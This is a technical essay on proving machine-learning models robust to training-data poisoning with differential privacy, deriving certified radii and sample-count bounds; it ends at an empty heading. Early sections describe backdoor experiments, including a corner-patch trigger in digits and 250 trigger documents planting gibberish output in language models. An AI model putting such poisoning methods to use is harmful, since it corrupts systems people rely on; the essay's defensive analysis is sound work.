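# The cost of certifying private training

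## Poisoned data, private training and what a certificate promises

Data poisoning means adding, removing or altering training examples to change what a machine-learning model does. It is possible because models learn from data that nobody has fully checked, such as text and images from the public web, answers from hired contractors, and records from strangers' phones. Researchers have proposed many defences, a few of which come with a proof that no poisoning up to a certain size can change a given prediction. One way to get such a proof is to start from differential privacy, a property of training procedures that computer scientists devised to stop a model from revealing what any one person's record contained. If no single record has much influence on the model, a handful of malicious records has limited influence too. Calculating that limit takes much more work, and most of that work involves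 trade-offs.

### A backdoor in a digit classifier

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, poisoned a small classifier of handwritten digits. They put a white patch in one corner of each of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled those images 7. They then added 9,000 ordinary images of the same digits, and further images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, all with correct labels. After training, the classifier labelled 60.5% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, although it had seen no patched images of those digits in training. It almost never made that mistake without the patch.

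This is a backdoor, an attack that leaves the model behaving normally until a trigger, here the patch, appears in its input. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) distinguish backdoors from untargeted poisoning, which lowers a model's performance in general, and from targeted poisoning, which makes it fail on particular inputs. They also distinguish attackers who can only slightly alter existing examples from attackers who can insert whatever they like. Certificates from differential privacy allow for the stronger attacker, who can give poisoned examples any content and any label and is limited only in how many there are.

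### Counting poisoned examples

That limit is natural because each poisoned example has to get into the training data somehow. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a poisoned comment on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in the final training corpus. To get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, an attacker would have to tamper with between 100,000 and a million pages, which is feasible with automated commenting.

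The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which reports an October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier work had usually described attacks by the percentage of the corpus the attacker controls, such as 0.1%, and the team tested whether that percentage matters. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the largest model had over 20 times as much training text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. As Anthropic describes it, a poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random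 tokens of gibberish. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual data, and repeated every setting with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but with 100, none did so reliably. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than twentyfold difference. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

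Later work mostly agrees that adding clean data does not reliably remove the effect of poisoned data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that 100 poisoned examples, planted to make a model leak its fine-tuning data, stayed about as effective as that data grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. In the digit experiment, clean data even helped the attacker. When the classifier was trained on the same 500 patched images without the 9,000 ordinary ones, it misread only 9.8% of patched test digits as 7s. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the contrast with clean images teaches the classifier to associate the label 7 with the patch rather than the shape of the digit.

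The figure of 250 documents, however, applies to an easy target. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a harder one, getting a software agent to run an attacker's command. In single training runs, they saw no effect from 250 documents and at most a faint one from 2,500. Percentages are still useful where the damage is general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse a language model gets at predicting clean text, and found that the loss grows as a power of the poisoned fraction.

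So a few hundred changed examples is a reasonable scale for judging a certificate. A certificate would have to tolerate 250 to match an attack that people have carried out, so one that tolerates ten falls well short. The comparison is loose because a web document differs from a labelled image. Also, the failure of 100 gibberish documents doesn't show that 100 better-designed ones would fail.

### Tested defences and certificates

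Most defences against poisoning are supported only by test results. A defender collects known attacks, trains a filter to recognise them, and reports how many it catches. Sosnin and colleagues point out that such a filter may not work against new kinds of attack, and past results support this. In federated learning, many users train a shared model without handing over their data. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists several methods for this setting that were designed to detect and down-weight malicious contributions but were defeated by later attacks. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports poisoning that can survive defences applied to the data itself.

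A certificate is a proof that no poisoning up to a stated size can change a given prediction, or push a given score below a stated bound. Write D for the training data, x for an input and g(D, x) for the prediction on x after training on D. A certificate of size R for x establishes that

g(D′, x) = g(D, x) for every dataset D′ that differs from D in at most R examples.

This statement covers every poisoning attack that makes at most R changes, including attacks not yet invented, because the datasets D′ include every dataset such an attack could produce. It also applies when the defender has the data only after the attack and doesn't know which examples are bad, which is the usual situation. If the attacker made at most R changes, the clean original is one of the datasets D′, so the prediction is the one that clean data would have given.

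The certified radius of a prediction is the largest number of changed training examples that its certificate covers. What counts as one change depends on the method. If the proof counts additions and removals, replacing one image with another is two changes. Each radius also applies to only one input. In the digit example, a certificate for a clean image of a 5 does not cover the same image with a patch on it. The defender needs a separate certificate for the patched image, which guarantees that the prediction for that image is the same as clean training would have given.

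A prediction can be stable and wrong, so researchers usually report certified accuracy. At a given size k, this is the fraction of test inputs for which the prediction c_i matches the true label y_i and the certified radius K_i is at least k. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right, and 620 of those have a radius of 5 or more. Its ordinary accuracy is 90% and its certified accuracy at 5 is 62%. The other 280 correct predictions may also withstand attacks of size 5. Certificates of this kind are sound, meaning that every certified prediction is safe up to its radius, but they may not cover every prediction that is safe.

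### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a limit, set by two numbers ε and δ, on how much one training record can change the distribution of a procedure's outputs. Let M be a randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

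The set E can be anything, and for poisoning a useful choice is the set of all models that classify a particular image as a 7. Suppose training on the clean data produces such a model in 10% of runs, and ε is 0.5. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, changing one record can raise the 10% to at most 16.5%, plus δ, which is normally tiny. A smaller ε gives a tighter limit. The limit loosens quickly as more records change, because the factor for k records is e^(kε) and δ grows as well. This weaker guarantee is called group privacy. With five changed records, the bound in the example is above 100%, so it rules nothing out.

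The definition leaves open what counts as a record, and a radius means little until that is fixed. Xie and colleagues work with two versions, one in which a record is a single training example and one in which it is everything a single user contributes. Under the second version, a malicious user with a thousand bad examples counts as one record. Web text raises the same problem because, as Anthropic notes, an attacker who is sure of getting one page into the data can make that page longer.

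### One step of DP-SGD

The standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which changes stochastic gradient descent in a few places. Ordinary gradient descent computes the direction to move the model's weights to reduce its errors on a batch of examples, then takes a small step in that direction.

It first draws a random batch, in the usual analysis by including each training example independently with a small probability γ. For each example in the batch it computes a separate gradient g_i, the direction that this example alone would favour, and clips it: if the gradient is longer than a fixed length C, it scales the gradient down to length C. It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, and updates the weights:

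w_new = w − (η/L) · (Σ clip(g_i) + noise),

where L is the batch size and η the learning rate, which sets how far to move.

Clipping limits how much a poisoned example can affect one training step. Even if an attacker crafts an image whose gradient is a hundred times longer than any other, clipping cuts that gradient to length C. The noise then obscures the image's remaining influence. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives batches of about 128 images, C = 1 and σ = 3 as typical settings for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images. With these settings, the noise in each coordinate is three times as large as the most that one image can contribute. A pattern shared by 128 gradients can more or less survive that much noise, but the influence of a single image is hard to detect.

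Eight passes over those 50,000 images take about 3,125 steps, each with a fresh batch and fresh noise, so two runs on exactly the same data end with different weights and sometimes different predictions. DP-SGD turns a dataset into a probability distribution over models, and each run produces one draw from it, called a sampled model. Fixing the random seed would make every run give the same model, but the guarantee would no longer apply, because it compares probabilities over the random draws.

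### The aggregated prediction

Privacy limits how far the distribution of trained models can shift, but it does not determine what any one sampled model will do. A certificate therefore needs a prediction that belongs to the distribution as a whole. For an input x and a class c, let p_c be the probability that a model freshly trained on D assigns x to c. The aggregated prediction is the class with the largest p_c. Xie and colleagues average the models' confidence in each class, where others count each model's predicted class as a vote. In both versions, the argument is that if the leading class is far enough ahead, the shift that a few changed records can cause is too small for another class to overtake it. An inequality in ε and δ determines how large the lead must be.

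The certificate concerns a probability over training runs that nobody can compute exactly, because no formula gives it for a deep neural network and the possible sequences of batches and noise are far too many to try. A defender can instead train many models independently and count their predictions. If 870 of 1,000 sampled models classify an image as a 5, the true probability is probably near 0.87, but a proof needs a confidence bound, a limit on the true probability that fails with at most a chosen small chance. The certificate can therefore also be wrong, with at most the same chance. The certificate does not cover a single sampled model used alone. About 13% of these models misclassify the image before any attack, and poisoning within the certified radius may raise that share considerably while 5 still wins the vote.

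This procedure requires training many models, and Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 for their estimates of certified accuracy. Each run uses the sensitive data again, so by their basic accounting a thousand models with a privacy loss of ε each have a total loss of 1,000ε. The clipping and noise that make the proof possible also make the models less accurate, which narrows the lead that the proof depends on. Partition aggregation, which trains one model on each of many disjoint parts of the data and takes a majority vote, avoids the random sampling but has other drawbacks.

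## From a privacy guarantee to a number of tolerated poisoned examples

Suppose that training on clean data makes class A the most probable prediction for some input, with probability p_A, and class B the runner-up, with probability p_B. An attacker then changes one training record. Either dataset can play the part of D in the definition of differential privacy, so the definition limits both how far p_A can fall and how far p_B can rise. Writing p′ for a probability after poisoning,

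p_A ≤ e^ε · p′_A + δ, and therefore p′_A ≥ e^(−ε) · (p_A − δ),

p′_B ≤ e^ε · p_B + δ.

Class A keeps its lead if the lowest possible p′_A is above the highest possible p′_B. Rearranging gives the condition

p_A > e^(2ε) · p_B + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

Every other class started at or below p_B, so the same condition covers them all. The factor is e^(2ε) because the attacker can use the same record to both lower A's probability and raise B's. If ε is 0.5 and δ is negligible, A needs about 2.7 times the probability of B. A prediction with 70% for A and 20% for B passes, and one with 60% and 30% fails.

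### The formula for several records

To get from the clean dataset to one with k changed records, change them one at a time and apply the privacy inequality at each step. After one change, a probability p has become at most e^ε · p + δ. After two, it is at most e^(2ε) · p + (e^ε + 1) · δ. After k, the sum of the δ terms is a geometric series, and the limit is

e^(kε) · p + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

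This is group privacy in its usual form. Putting it into the condition for A to keep its lead, and multiplying through by e^ε − 1, leaves

p_A · (e^ε − 1) + δ > e^(2kε) · [p_B · (e^ε − 1) + δ].

Taking logarithms gives the result that Xie and colleagues proved. The prediction cannot change as long as k is below

K = (1/2ε) · log { [p_A · (e^ε − 1) + δ] / [p_B · (e^ε − 1) + δ] }.

The certified radius is the largest whole number below K. When δ is negligible, K is roughly log(p_A/p_B)/(2ε), so halving ε doubles the radius if the probabilities stay the same. More confident predictions help less, since going from 90% against 10% to 99% against 1% also only about doubles it. Xie and colleagues proved the formula for malicious users, then for single training examples. It holds however a private training method achieves its ε. In practice, a defender uses a lower confidence bound for p_A and an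 upper one for p_B.

The same chain of inequalities also protects a score. Let J be a score between 0 and b, averaged over training runs. After k changes, the average is at least

e^(−kε) · J − bδ · (1 − e^(−kε))/(e^ε − 1).

This kind of certificate weakens gradually as the number of poisoned records grows, whereas a certified prediction is guaranteed only up to its radius. With ε at 0.15 and a negligible δ, an attacker must poison at least five records to halve the score.

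### Where the argument came from

Lecuyer and colleagues (2019) first used differential privacy to certify predictions against attackers who alter the test input. They averaged the classifier's outputs over many noisy copies of the input, so a small change to the input could only slightly change the average. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) applied the idea to training data and derived the bound on a score. Xie and colleagues built on both papers when they extended the argument to federated learning.

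Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, describe the 2019 result on training data as a statistical guarantee across a dataset. They present their own result as the first use of differential privacy to certify individual predictions against poisoning. Sources of randomness other than privacy noise also work. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, describes training an ensemble on randomly flipped labels, where again a larger lead gives a larger certified radius.

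### A worked example

The radii below are approximate calculations, not published results. They use the CIFAR-10 settings from *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, which are a sampling rate γ of 128/50,000 (0.00256), a σ of 3, and eight passes (about 3,125 steps).

In units of the clipping length, a record that enters a batch shifts the sum of gradients by at most 1. When σ/γ is as large as it is here, about 1,172, the step behaves much like one that always includes the record but adds noise of standard deviation σ/γ. One record then shifts the result of a step by 1/1,172 of a standard deviation. Over T steps, the combined shift grows with the square root of T, so the total is

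μ = γ · √T / σ ≈ 0.00256 × 55.9 / 3 ≈ 0.048.

Someone who saw every noisy update and wanted to know whether the record was in the data would have to tell apart two bell curves whose centres are 0.048 standard deviations apart. For two such curves, there is an exact formula for the smallest δ that goes with each ε:

δ(ε) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Setting δ to 0.00001, a conventional choice, gives an ε of about 0.15.

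In a two-class problem where A has probability 0.9 and B has 0.1, the formula of Xie and colleagues gives K ≈ 7.2, so the certificate covers seven changed records.

### Choosing a different δ

Tolerating only seven poisoned examples is a poor result for so much noise, partly because of the choice of δ. The same training procedure satisfies many pairs of ε and δ, and (0.15, 0.00001) is only one of them. People who care about privacy insist on a tiny δ because a larger one could allow a serious privacy breach. For example, a procedure that published each person's record with a 2% chance would satisfy the definition of differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.02.

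Such values are acceptable in a certificate against poisoning. At ε = 0, the formula above gives δ ≈ 0.019, so one record can move any class probability by at most 1.9 percentage points. A leads B by 80 points, and each changed record reduces that lead by at most 3.8 points, so the lead survives 21 changes. The radius has tripled with the same models, noise and group-privacy argument as before.

The group-privacy argument itself is also somewhat loose, because it assumes that every record in the chain has the largest effect the single-record guarantee allows. *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* notes that most work on group privacy designs a mechanism for one record and then applies a generic conversion. For Gaussian noise, this conversion gives a looser bound than necessary. Starting from ε = 0.15, it allows B's probability to grow by a factor of about 52 when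 26 records change, so the bound rules out nothing.

A direct calculation does much better. Under the Gaussian approximation, changing 26 records shifts the result by 26 × 0.048, or about 1.24 standard deviations. Substituting 1.24 for μ in the formula for δ(ε) gives a privacy guarantee for groups of 26 with ε = 0.82 and δ = 0.256. This guarantee would be nearly worthless to the people in the data, but it limits B's probability to 2.27 × 0.1 + 0.256, or about 48%, so A still wins. With 27 changes, the limit passes 50% and the certificate no longer holds.

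### The condition on the whole privacy profile

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* turns this search for a good ε into a general method. A privacy profile is the function that gives, for every ε, the smallest δ for which a procedure is (ε, δ)-private. Let δ_k(ε) be the profile for a particular kind of change involving k records. Class A keeps its lead if

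max over ε of e^(−ε) · (p_A − δ_k(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε) · (1 − p_B − δ_k(ε)) > 1.

The first term is the lowest probability that A can have after poisoning. It is the inequality from the start of the derivation, with the most favourable ε. The second is the lowest probability that the prediction is anything other than B, so 1 minus this term is the highest probability B can have. The two maxima can use different values of ε, including negative ones, which the usual definition of privacy leaves out. Under the Gaussian approximation, the whole condition reduces to

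k < [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)] / (2μ),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. For 0.9 and 0.1, the right-hand side is 26.9.

The "dual" in the title refers to the privacy profile. The "primal" description of the same guarantee is a trade-off curve from hypothesis testing. For tests that use a trained model to classify its training data as clean or poisoned, the curve gives the smallest possible rate of missed poisonings at each rate of false alarms. The two descriptions contain the same information, and earlier work derived certificates from the curve. However, there is no workable general procedure for combining the curves of thousands of steps, especially when the steps differ in kind.

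Privacy profiles are easier to combine. For each step, software computes the distribution of the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability on one dataset and its probability on the other. Losses from independent steps add up, so convolving their distributions gives the distribution of the total loss. A single formula then turns that distribution into a profile. The paper's implementation uses Google's differential privacy library to compute an upper bound on the profile, so rounding can only make the certified radius smaller. The same procedure can include noise added to the test image, which extends the certificate to an attacker who tampers with both the training data and that image.

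### Additions, removals and alterations

An attacker who can make R changes may add R records, remove R, or do some of each, with slightly different effects on DP-SGD. If the attacker removes r₋ records and adds r₊, the number of removed records that would have been in a given clean batch follows a binomial distribution, as does the number of added records in a poisoned batch. In the worst case, the two groups shift the sum of gradients in opposite directions. The method compares two mixtures of normal distributions with binomial weights. The components of one are centred at 0, 1, 2, …, r₋, and those of the other at 0, −1, −2, …, −r₊.

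There are R + 1 ways to split R changes between removals and additions, and the method computes a profile for each, so a radius of 26 takes 27 computations. It tests the condition on each profile separately and takes the worst result. Taking the largest δ at each ε across all the splits and applying the condition once would be quicker, but it would give a weaker certificate. The combined profile could assume only additions at one value of ε and only removals at another, although a real attacker has to choose a single split.

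In the running example this hardly matters, because every split of 26 changes produces nearly the same shift. The paper illustrates the difference with 100 changes and a σ of only 0.05. When the splits are treated separately, the bound for DP-SGD is tight in the black-box sense, meaning that no certificate can do better if it relies only on the noise, the sampling rate, the clipping and the class probabilities.

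Since an altered record counts as two changes here, a radius of 26 covers 26 inserted images but only 13 altered ones, even if the attacker alters only their labels. Papers are not always clear about how they count altered records. Liu and colleagues allow additions, deletions and modifications, and measure the distance between datasets by their symmetric difference, the number of records that appear in only one of them, so a modified record counts twice. But they also describe the distance as the smallest number of operations that turns one dataset into the other, and under that definition a modification could count once.

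### The Rényi certificate and an error in it

Before privacy profiles, the main alternative to the (ε, δ) formula was Rényi differential privacy. It limits an average of powers of the likelihood ratio between the two output distributions. For an order α above 1, and output densities p and q, the Rényi divergence is

D_α = 1/(α − 1) · ln ∫ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x))^α dx.

Its attraction is that bounds on the divergence for successive training steps simply add up. If the total is at most ρ, then for any set E of possible models,

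Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ (e^ρ · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E])^((α−1)/α).

Liu and colleagues used this inequality instead of the (ε, δ) one to bound p_A from below and p_B from above. A binary search then finds the largest number of changes for which the bounds do not cross. They reported that, on three image datasets including CIFAR-10, their defence tolerated more than twice as many poisoned examples as earlier certificates.

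Their gain depended on a new group-privacy theorem specific to DP-SGD. If each record enters a batch with probability γ, at least one of k changed records enters it with probability 1 − (1 − γ)^k. The theorem replaces γ with this larger probability and leaves the noise σ unchanged.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* found a mistake in that last step. The supporting argument assumes that k changed records together can move the sum of gradients by at most one clipping length. Clipping guarantees this for one record, but k changed records in the same batch can move the sum by up to k clipping lengths. The sensitivity, meaning the furthest the change can move the sum, is therefore k clipping lengths. The corrected theorem keeps the larger sampling probability and also divides the noise σ by k.

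Any published radius above 1 that rests on the original theorem therefore lacks a valid proof. The error in such a radius depends on how often changed records share a batch, so it is serious for large batches and small datasets. With 26 changed records in the running example, only about 0.2% of batches contain two or more of them, and the original theorem understates the average shift by about 3%. If training instead sampled one example in ten and the attacker changed 20, an average batch would contain two changed records, but the theorem would allow for an average shift of only 0.88.

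The correction is valid but very pessimistic, since it treats every batch that contains a changed record as if it contained all k. In the running example, the Rényi certificate gives a radius of about 17 with the original theorem and 3 with the corrected one. The calculation with privacy profiles gives 26, so 17 is safe here, though the original theorem doesn't prove it. The published radii need to be recomputed because scaling them down by a fixed factor won't correct them. It is preferable to use the binomial mixtures, which account for how many changed records share a batch.

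The question also affects later work from the same group. *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) certifies policies that learn from recorded play. They take their basic inequality from the 2023 paper and use group privacy to extend it to several changed records, but they do not state which group-privacy bound they used. If they used the faulty one, some of their results would be affected more than others.

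Some of their radii count transitions, the single steps of a recorded game. They drew batches of 32 from two million transitions, so changed ones would almost never share a batch and the error would be negligible. Other radii count trajectories, which are whole recorded episodes, and one game had only 976 of these. At the highest noise level, their average certificate for that game covers 102 changed trajectories. If each batch held 32 trajectories, it would contain more than three changed ones on average. The theorem would account for at most one, so those radii are doubtful until somebody checks the code.

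### How much the accounting matters

All the figures for the running example describe the same training procedure and the same class probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1.

| Method of calculation | Certified changes (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Formula of Xie and colleagues, δ = 0.00001 | 7 |
| Same formula, as ε approaches 0 | 21 |
| Rényi certificate, original group theorem (proof invalid) | 17 |
| Rényi certificate, corrected group theorem | 3 |
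| Privacy profile | 26 |

Going from 7 to 26 requires a better calculation but no new models. Most of the gain comes from no longer choosing a tiny δ, and the rest from analysing the whole group of changed records at once. There is a similar effect in the reinforcement-learning experiments. For one combination of game, algorithm and noise level, Liu and colleagues report an average radius of 160 changed transitions with the Rényi method and 20.5 with the (ε, δ) method.

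Once the accounting is tight, only the training procedure and the class probabilities can change the radius. In the two-class example, the radius is about 5 when the top probability is 0.6 and about 48 when it is 0.99. Longer training reduces the radius because μ grows with the square root of the number of steps. With 15 passes over the data, the radius at a top probability of 0.9 falls from 26 to about 19.

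These numbers are all far below the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in language models. Certifying 250 changes at a top probability of 0.9 would require a μ about nine times smaller, which means raising σ from 3 to 28 or stopping after about 36 steps instead of 3,125. If the training stayed the same, the top probability would have to be within about 10⁻³² of 1, and no feasible number of sampled models could establish that.

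## How many models must be trained

The radii in the running example treat the class probabilities as known, but the defender has only a count of votes, which depends partly on chance. In the example, 870 of 1,000 sampled models classify the image as a 5, and using 0.87 as the probability gives a certified radius of 23. If the true probability is 0.85, the correct radius is only 21, yet a class with that probability gets 870 or more votes about 4% of the time, which is too high a failure rate for a proof.

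If the defender uses confidence bounds instead of the estimates, the chance that bad luck makes the radius too large is at most α, a small value that the defender chooses in advance and usually sets to 0.001. The bounds always shrink the radius. Training more models recovers part of what is lost, and how much depends on what the models output and how far they agree.

### Counting votes

Independent training runs vote independently, so the number of votes for a class follows a binomial distribution. The standard tool for this case is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. If x of n models vote for class A, the lower bound is

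p_low = the smallest p for which Pr[Binomial(n, p) ≥ x] > α.

The defender rules out every value of p for which the chance of getting at least that many votes is below one in a thousand. For 870 votes out of 1,000, p_low is about 0.834, and the radius falls from 23 to 20.

With two classes, the upper bound for B is 1 − p_low. The same bound holds with more classes, because the probabilities of all classes other than A add up to at most 1 − p_low. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that most work on certificates uses this bound. He also points out that Clopper-Pearson intervals are the shortest possible without extra randomness, so another formula of the same kind would not help.

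### When every model agrees

The best result a defender can hope for is a unanimous vote. If the true probability of class A is p, all n models vote for it with probability p^n. The defender can rule out p only if p^n is at most α, so the lower bound is

p_low = α^(1/n).

The number of models trained limits how high a probability can be certified. Even if only one training run in a billion would misclassify the image, training 100 models with α = 0.001 can't establish a probability of correct classification above 0.933. Ten unanimous models give a lower bound of 0.501, barely a majority, and it takes eleven to certify the prediction against a single changed record in the running example.

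The table gives approximate figures for that example, with two classes and α = 0.001. It compares a unanimous vote with one in which 90% of the models agree.

| Models trained | Lower bound, all agree | Certified changes | Lower bound, 90% agree | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.871 | 23 | 0.707 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 31 | 0.775 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 51 | 0.867 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 67 | 0.890 | 25 |
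| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 79 | 0.897 | 26 |

In the unanimous case, the probability that the defender can't account for, 1 − p_low, is roughly ln(1/α)/n, or 6.9/n, so training ten times as many models cuts it to about a tenth. But the radius depends on Φ⁻¹(p_low), the point on a bell curve with an area of 1 − p_low to its right. The tail thins out so quickly that cutting this area to a tenth moves the point only slightly. Going from 100 models to 1,000 moves it by 0.96 standard deviations, the next factor of ten by 0.74, and the one after that by 0.61. The radius therefore grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of n. A radius of 100 would take about 7.5 million models, all in agreement.

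Extra models stop helping even sooner if the models disagree. When the true probability is 0.9, the lower bound approaches 0.9 as n grows, so the radius can never exceed 26. The gap between the bound and the true value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so 1,000 models certify 23 changes and another 9,000 raise that only to 25. At that point, the defender would do better to look for a training procedure whose models agree more often.

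### Averaging confidences

Where a method averages confidences instead of counting votes, the binomial distribution no longer applies, because a confidence of 0.8 isn't a yes-or-no outcome. Hoeffding's inequality covers independent values between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution:

p_low = average − √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

Xie and colleagues used this formula, with α = 0.01, to adjust their estimates from 1,000 models. The adjustment lowers the leading class's average confidence by 0.048 and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. In one of their settings for CIFAR images, ε = 0.1451 and δ = 0.0029 for each user. If the average confidences were 0.9 and 0.1, their formula for K would give 7.05 without the adjustment and 5.70 with it, so the certificate would cover five malicious users instead of seven.

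Hoeffding's inequality subtracts the same amount however closely the models agree. With α = 0.001 and 1,000 models that all have full confidence in one class, it gives a lower bound of 0.941, while Clopper-Pearson gives 0.993 for a unanimous vote. In the running example, the radius would be 32 instead of 51, and reaching 51 with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 73,000 models. A defender can instead count the same models' votes and use Clopper-Pearson, but the certificate then applies to the majority vote and not to the average.

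Some other bounds on averages are tighter when the values vary little. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses one from the literature on betting, which is computed from how much a gambler could have won by betting against each candidate value of the mean. The paper applies this bound directly to the lead, which is the confidence in the top class minus the highest confidence in any other class. This suits the simplest poisoning certificate, with ε = 0, because that certificate depends only on the lead, which a changed record reduces by a fixed amount. The certificate that uses the whole privacy profile requires the two probabilities separately.

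### More than two classes

The shortcut of giving the runner-up, B, everything that A leaves over produces a loose bound when the remaining votes are scattered. Suppose 600 of 1,000 models vote for A in a ten-class problem, and no other class gets more than 50 votes. The lower bound for A is about 0.551, so the shortcut sets the upper bound for B at about 0.449, and the certificate in the running example covers only two changes.

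Bounding B directly is much better, but it takes some care. The defender learns which class is the runner-up from the same votes, and some other class may have been unlucky. The bounds therefore have to hold for all the classes at once. SimuEM, a method from Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), does this by dividing the allowed error equally. With C classes, A gets a Clopper-Pearson lower bound at level α/C, and every other class i, with x_i votes, gets the upper bound

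the largest p for which Pr[Binomial(n, p) ≤ x_i] > α/C.

The highest of these upper bounds replaces p_B. In the example, A's lower bound drops slightly to 0.541, but B's upper bound falls to about 0.081, and the radius rises from 2 to 15. Even where dividing α by ten brings no benefit, it lowers the radius only slightly, for example from 51 to 49 for a unanimous vote of 1,000 models.

### Rewards, and whether 500 plays are 500 draws

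For a policy that plays a game, the quantity to certify is an expected reward, and Liu and colleagues estimated it with the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. This inequality concerns the whole distribution of rewards. Let F(x) be the true probability that a reward is at most x, and F̂(x) the share of m observed rewards that are at most x. With probability at least 1 − α, the two differ by no more than

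w = √(ln(2/α)/(2m))

at every x simultaneously. If rewards lie between 0 and b, the expected reward is the area under 1 − F(x) from 0 to b, so it is at least the area under 1 − F̂(x) − w, counting negative stretches as zero. The deduction is at most w times b. It is smaller if no observed reward came near b, which is the advantage over applying Hoeffding's inequality to the average. The inequality printed in the paper has the opposite sign in front of w, which would raise the estimate instead of lowering it. That is probably a misprint, but anyone reusing the formula should correct it.

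Liu and colleagues trained 50 policies for each game, played each one ten times, and set m to 500. With α = 0.001, w is 0.087, so the deduction is at most 8.7% of the maximum reward.

However, the inequality requires independent draws, and ten plays of one policy are not independent because they share the noise that went into training it. If a training run produces a poor policy, all ten of its plays will tend to score badly. In a game with no randomness, the ten plays would be identical, and the 500 results would contain only 50 independent draws.

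If a fraction ρ of the variation in rewards comes from differences between policies, then 500 plays, ten from each of 50 policies, are worth about 500/(1 + 9ρ) independent plays, by a standard rule of thumb from survey sampling. That is 263 plays when ρ is 0.1 and 91 when ρ is 0.5. Private training adds fresh noise to every run, so ρ is very unlikely to be zero.

The defender can get a valid bound from the same data by averaging each policy's ten plays and applying Hoeffding's inequality to the 50 averages, which are independent and have the right expected value. The deduction then grows to 26% of the maximum reward. For a policy that averages half the maximum, the lower bound on clean reward drops from about 41% of the maximum to 24%, before any allowance for poisoning. A bound that adapts to the variance could recover some of this loss if the policies are similar.

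So 500 plays from 50 policies do not count as 500 draws. The paper's main result is that the reward in the game Freeway falls by at most half when 7.17% of the recorded episodes are poisoned. This result uses the narrower deduction and would probably be weaker with a valid one. Extra plays still help by reducing the noise from the game, but reducing the noise from training requires extra policies.

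### How many models researchers have trained

Published work has used between 50 and 1,000 models. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 for certified accuracy and 100 for their bounds on how far an attack can succeed. Their main plots of certified accuracy use plain averages in the formula, with no confidence bound, because the aim was to show how the radius depends on ε. Separate plots at 99% confidence have the same shape but smaller radii. They also include a smaller version for CIFAR, with 70 models and 80% confidence, that tolerates about four malicious users. At 80% confidence, the bound for any given image has up to a one in five chance of being wrong.

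Liu and colleagues also use their 50 policies to certify individual actions. Each policy casts one vote, so the independence problem doesn't arise, but the ceiling still applies. With 50 voters, α = 0.001 and three possible actions, no action can have a proven probability above about 0.85. Every state in which all the policies agree therefore gets the same radius, whether the true probability is 0.95 or 0.9999. More policies would probably raise the largest radii considerably. In the running example, the ceiling more than doubles when the number of models rises from 50 to 1,000.

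*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses Clopper-Pearson intervals and lists its noise level, clipping length, batch size and number of passes over the data, but not the number of models sampled or the confidence level. This omission matters because two teams with identical training procedures and equally reliable models could report maximum radii of 23 and 51 if one trained 50 models and the other 1,000. It also makes the paper's certified accuracies hard to compare with those in other papers.

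### Sampling the input instead of the training

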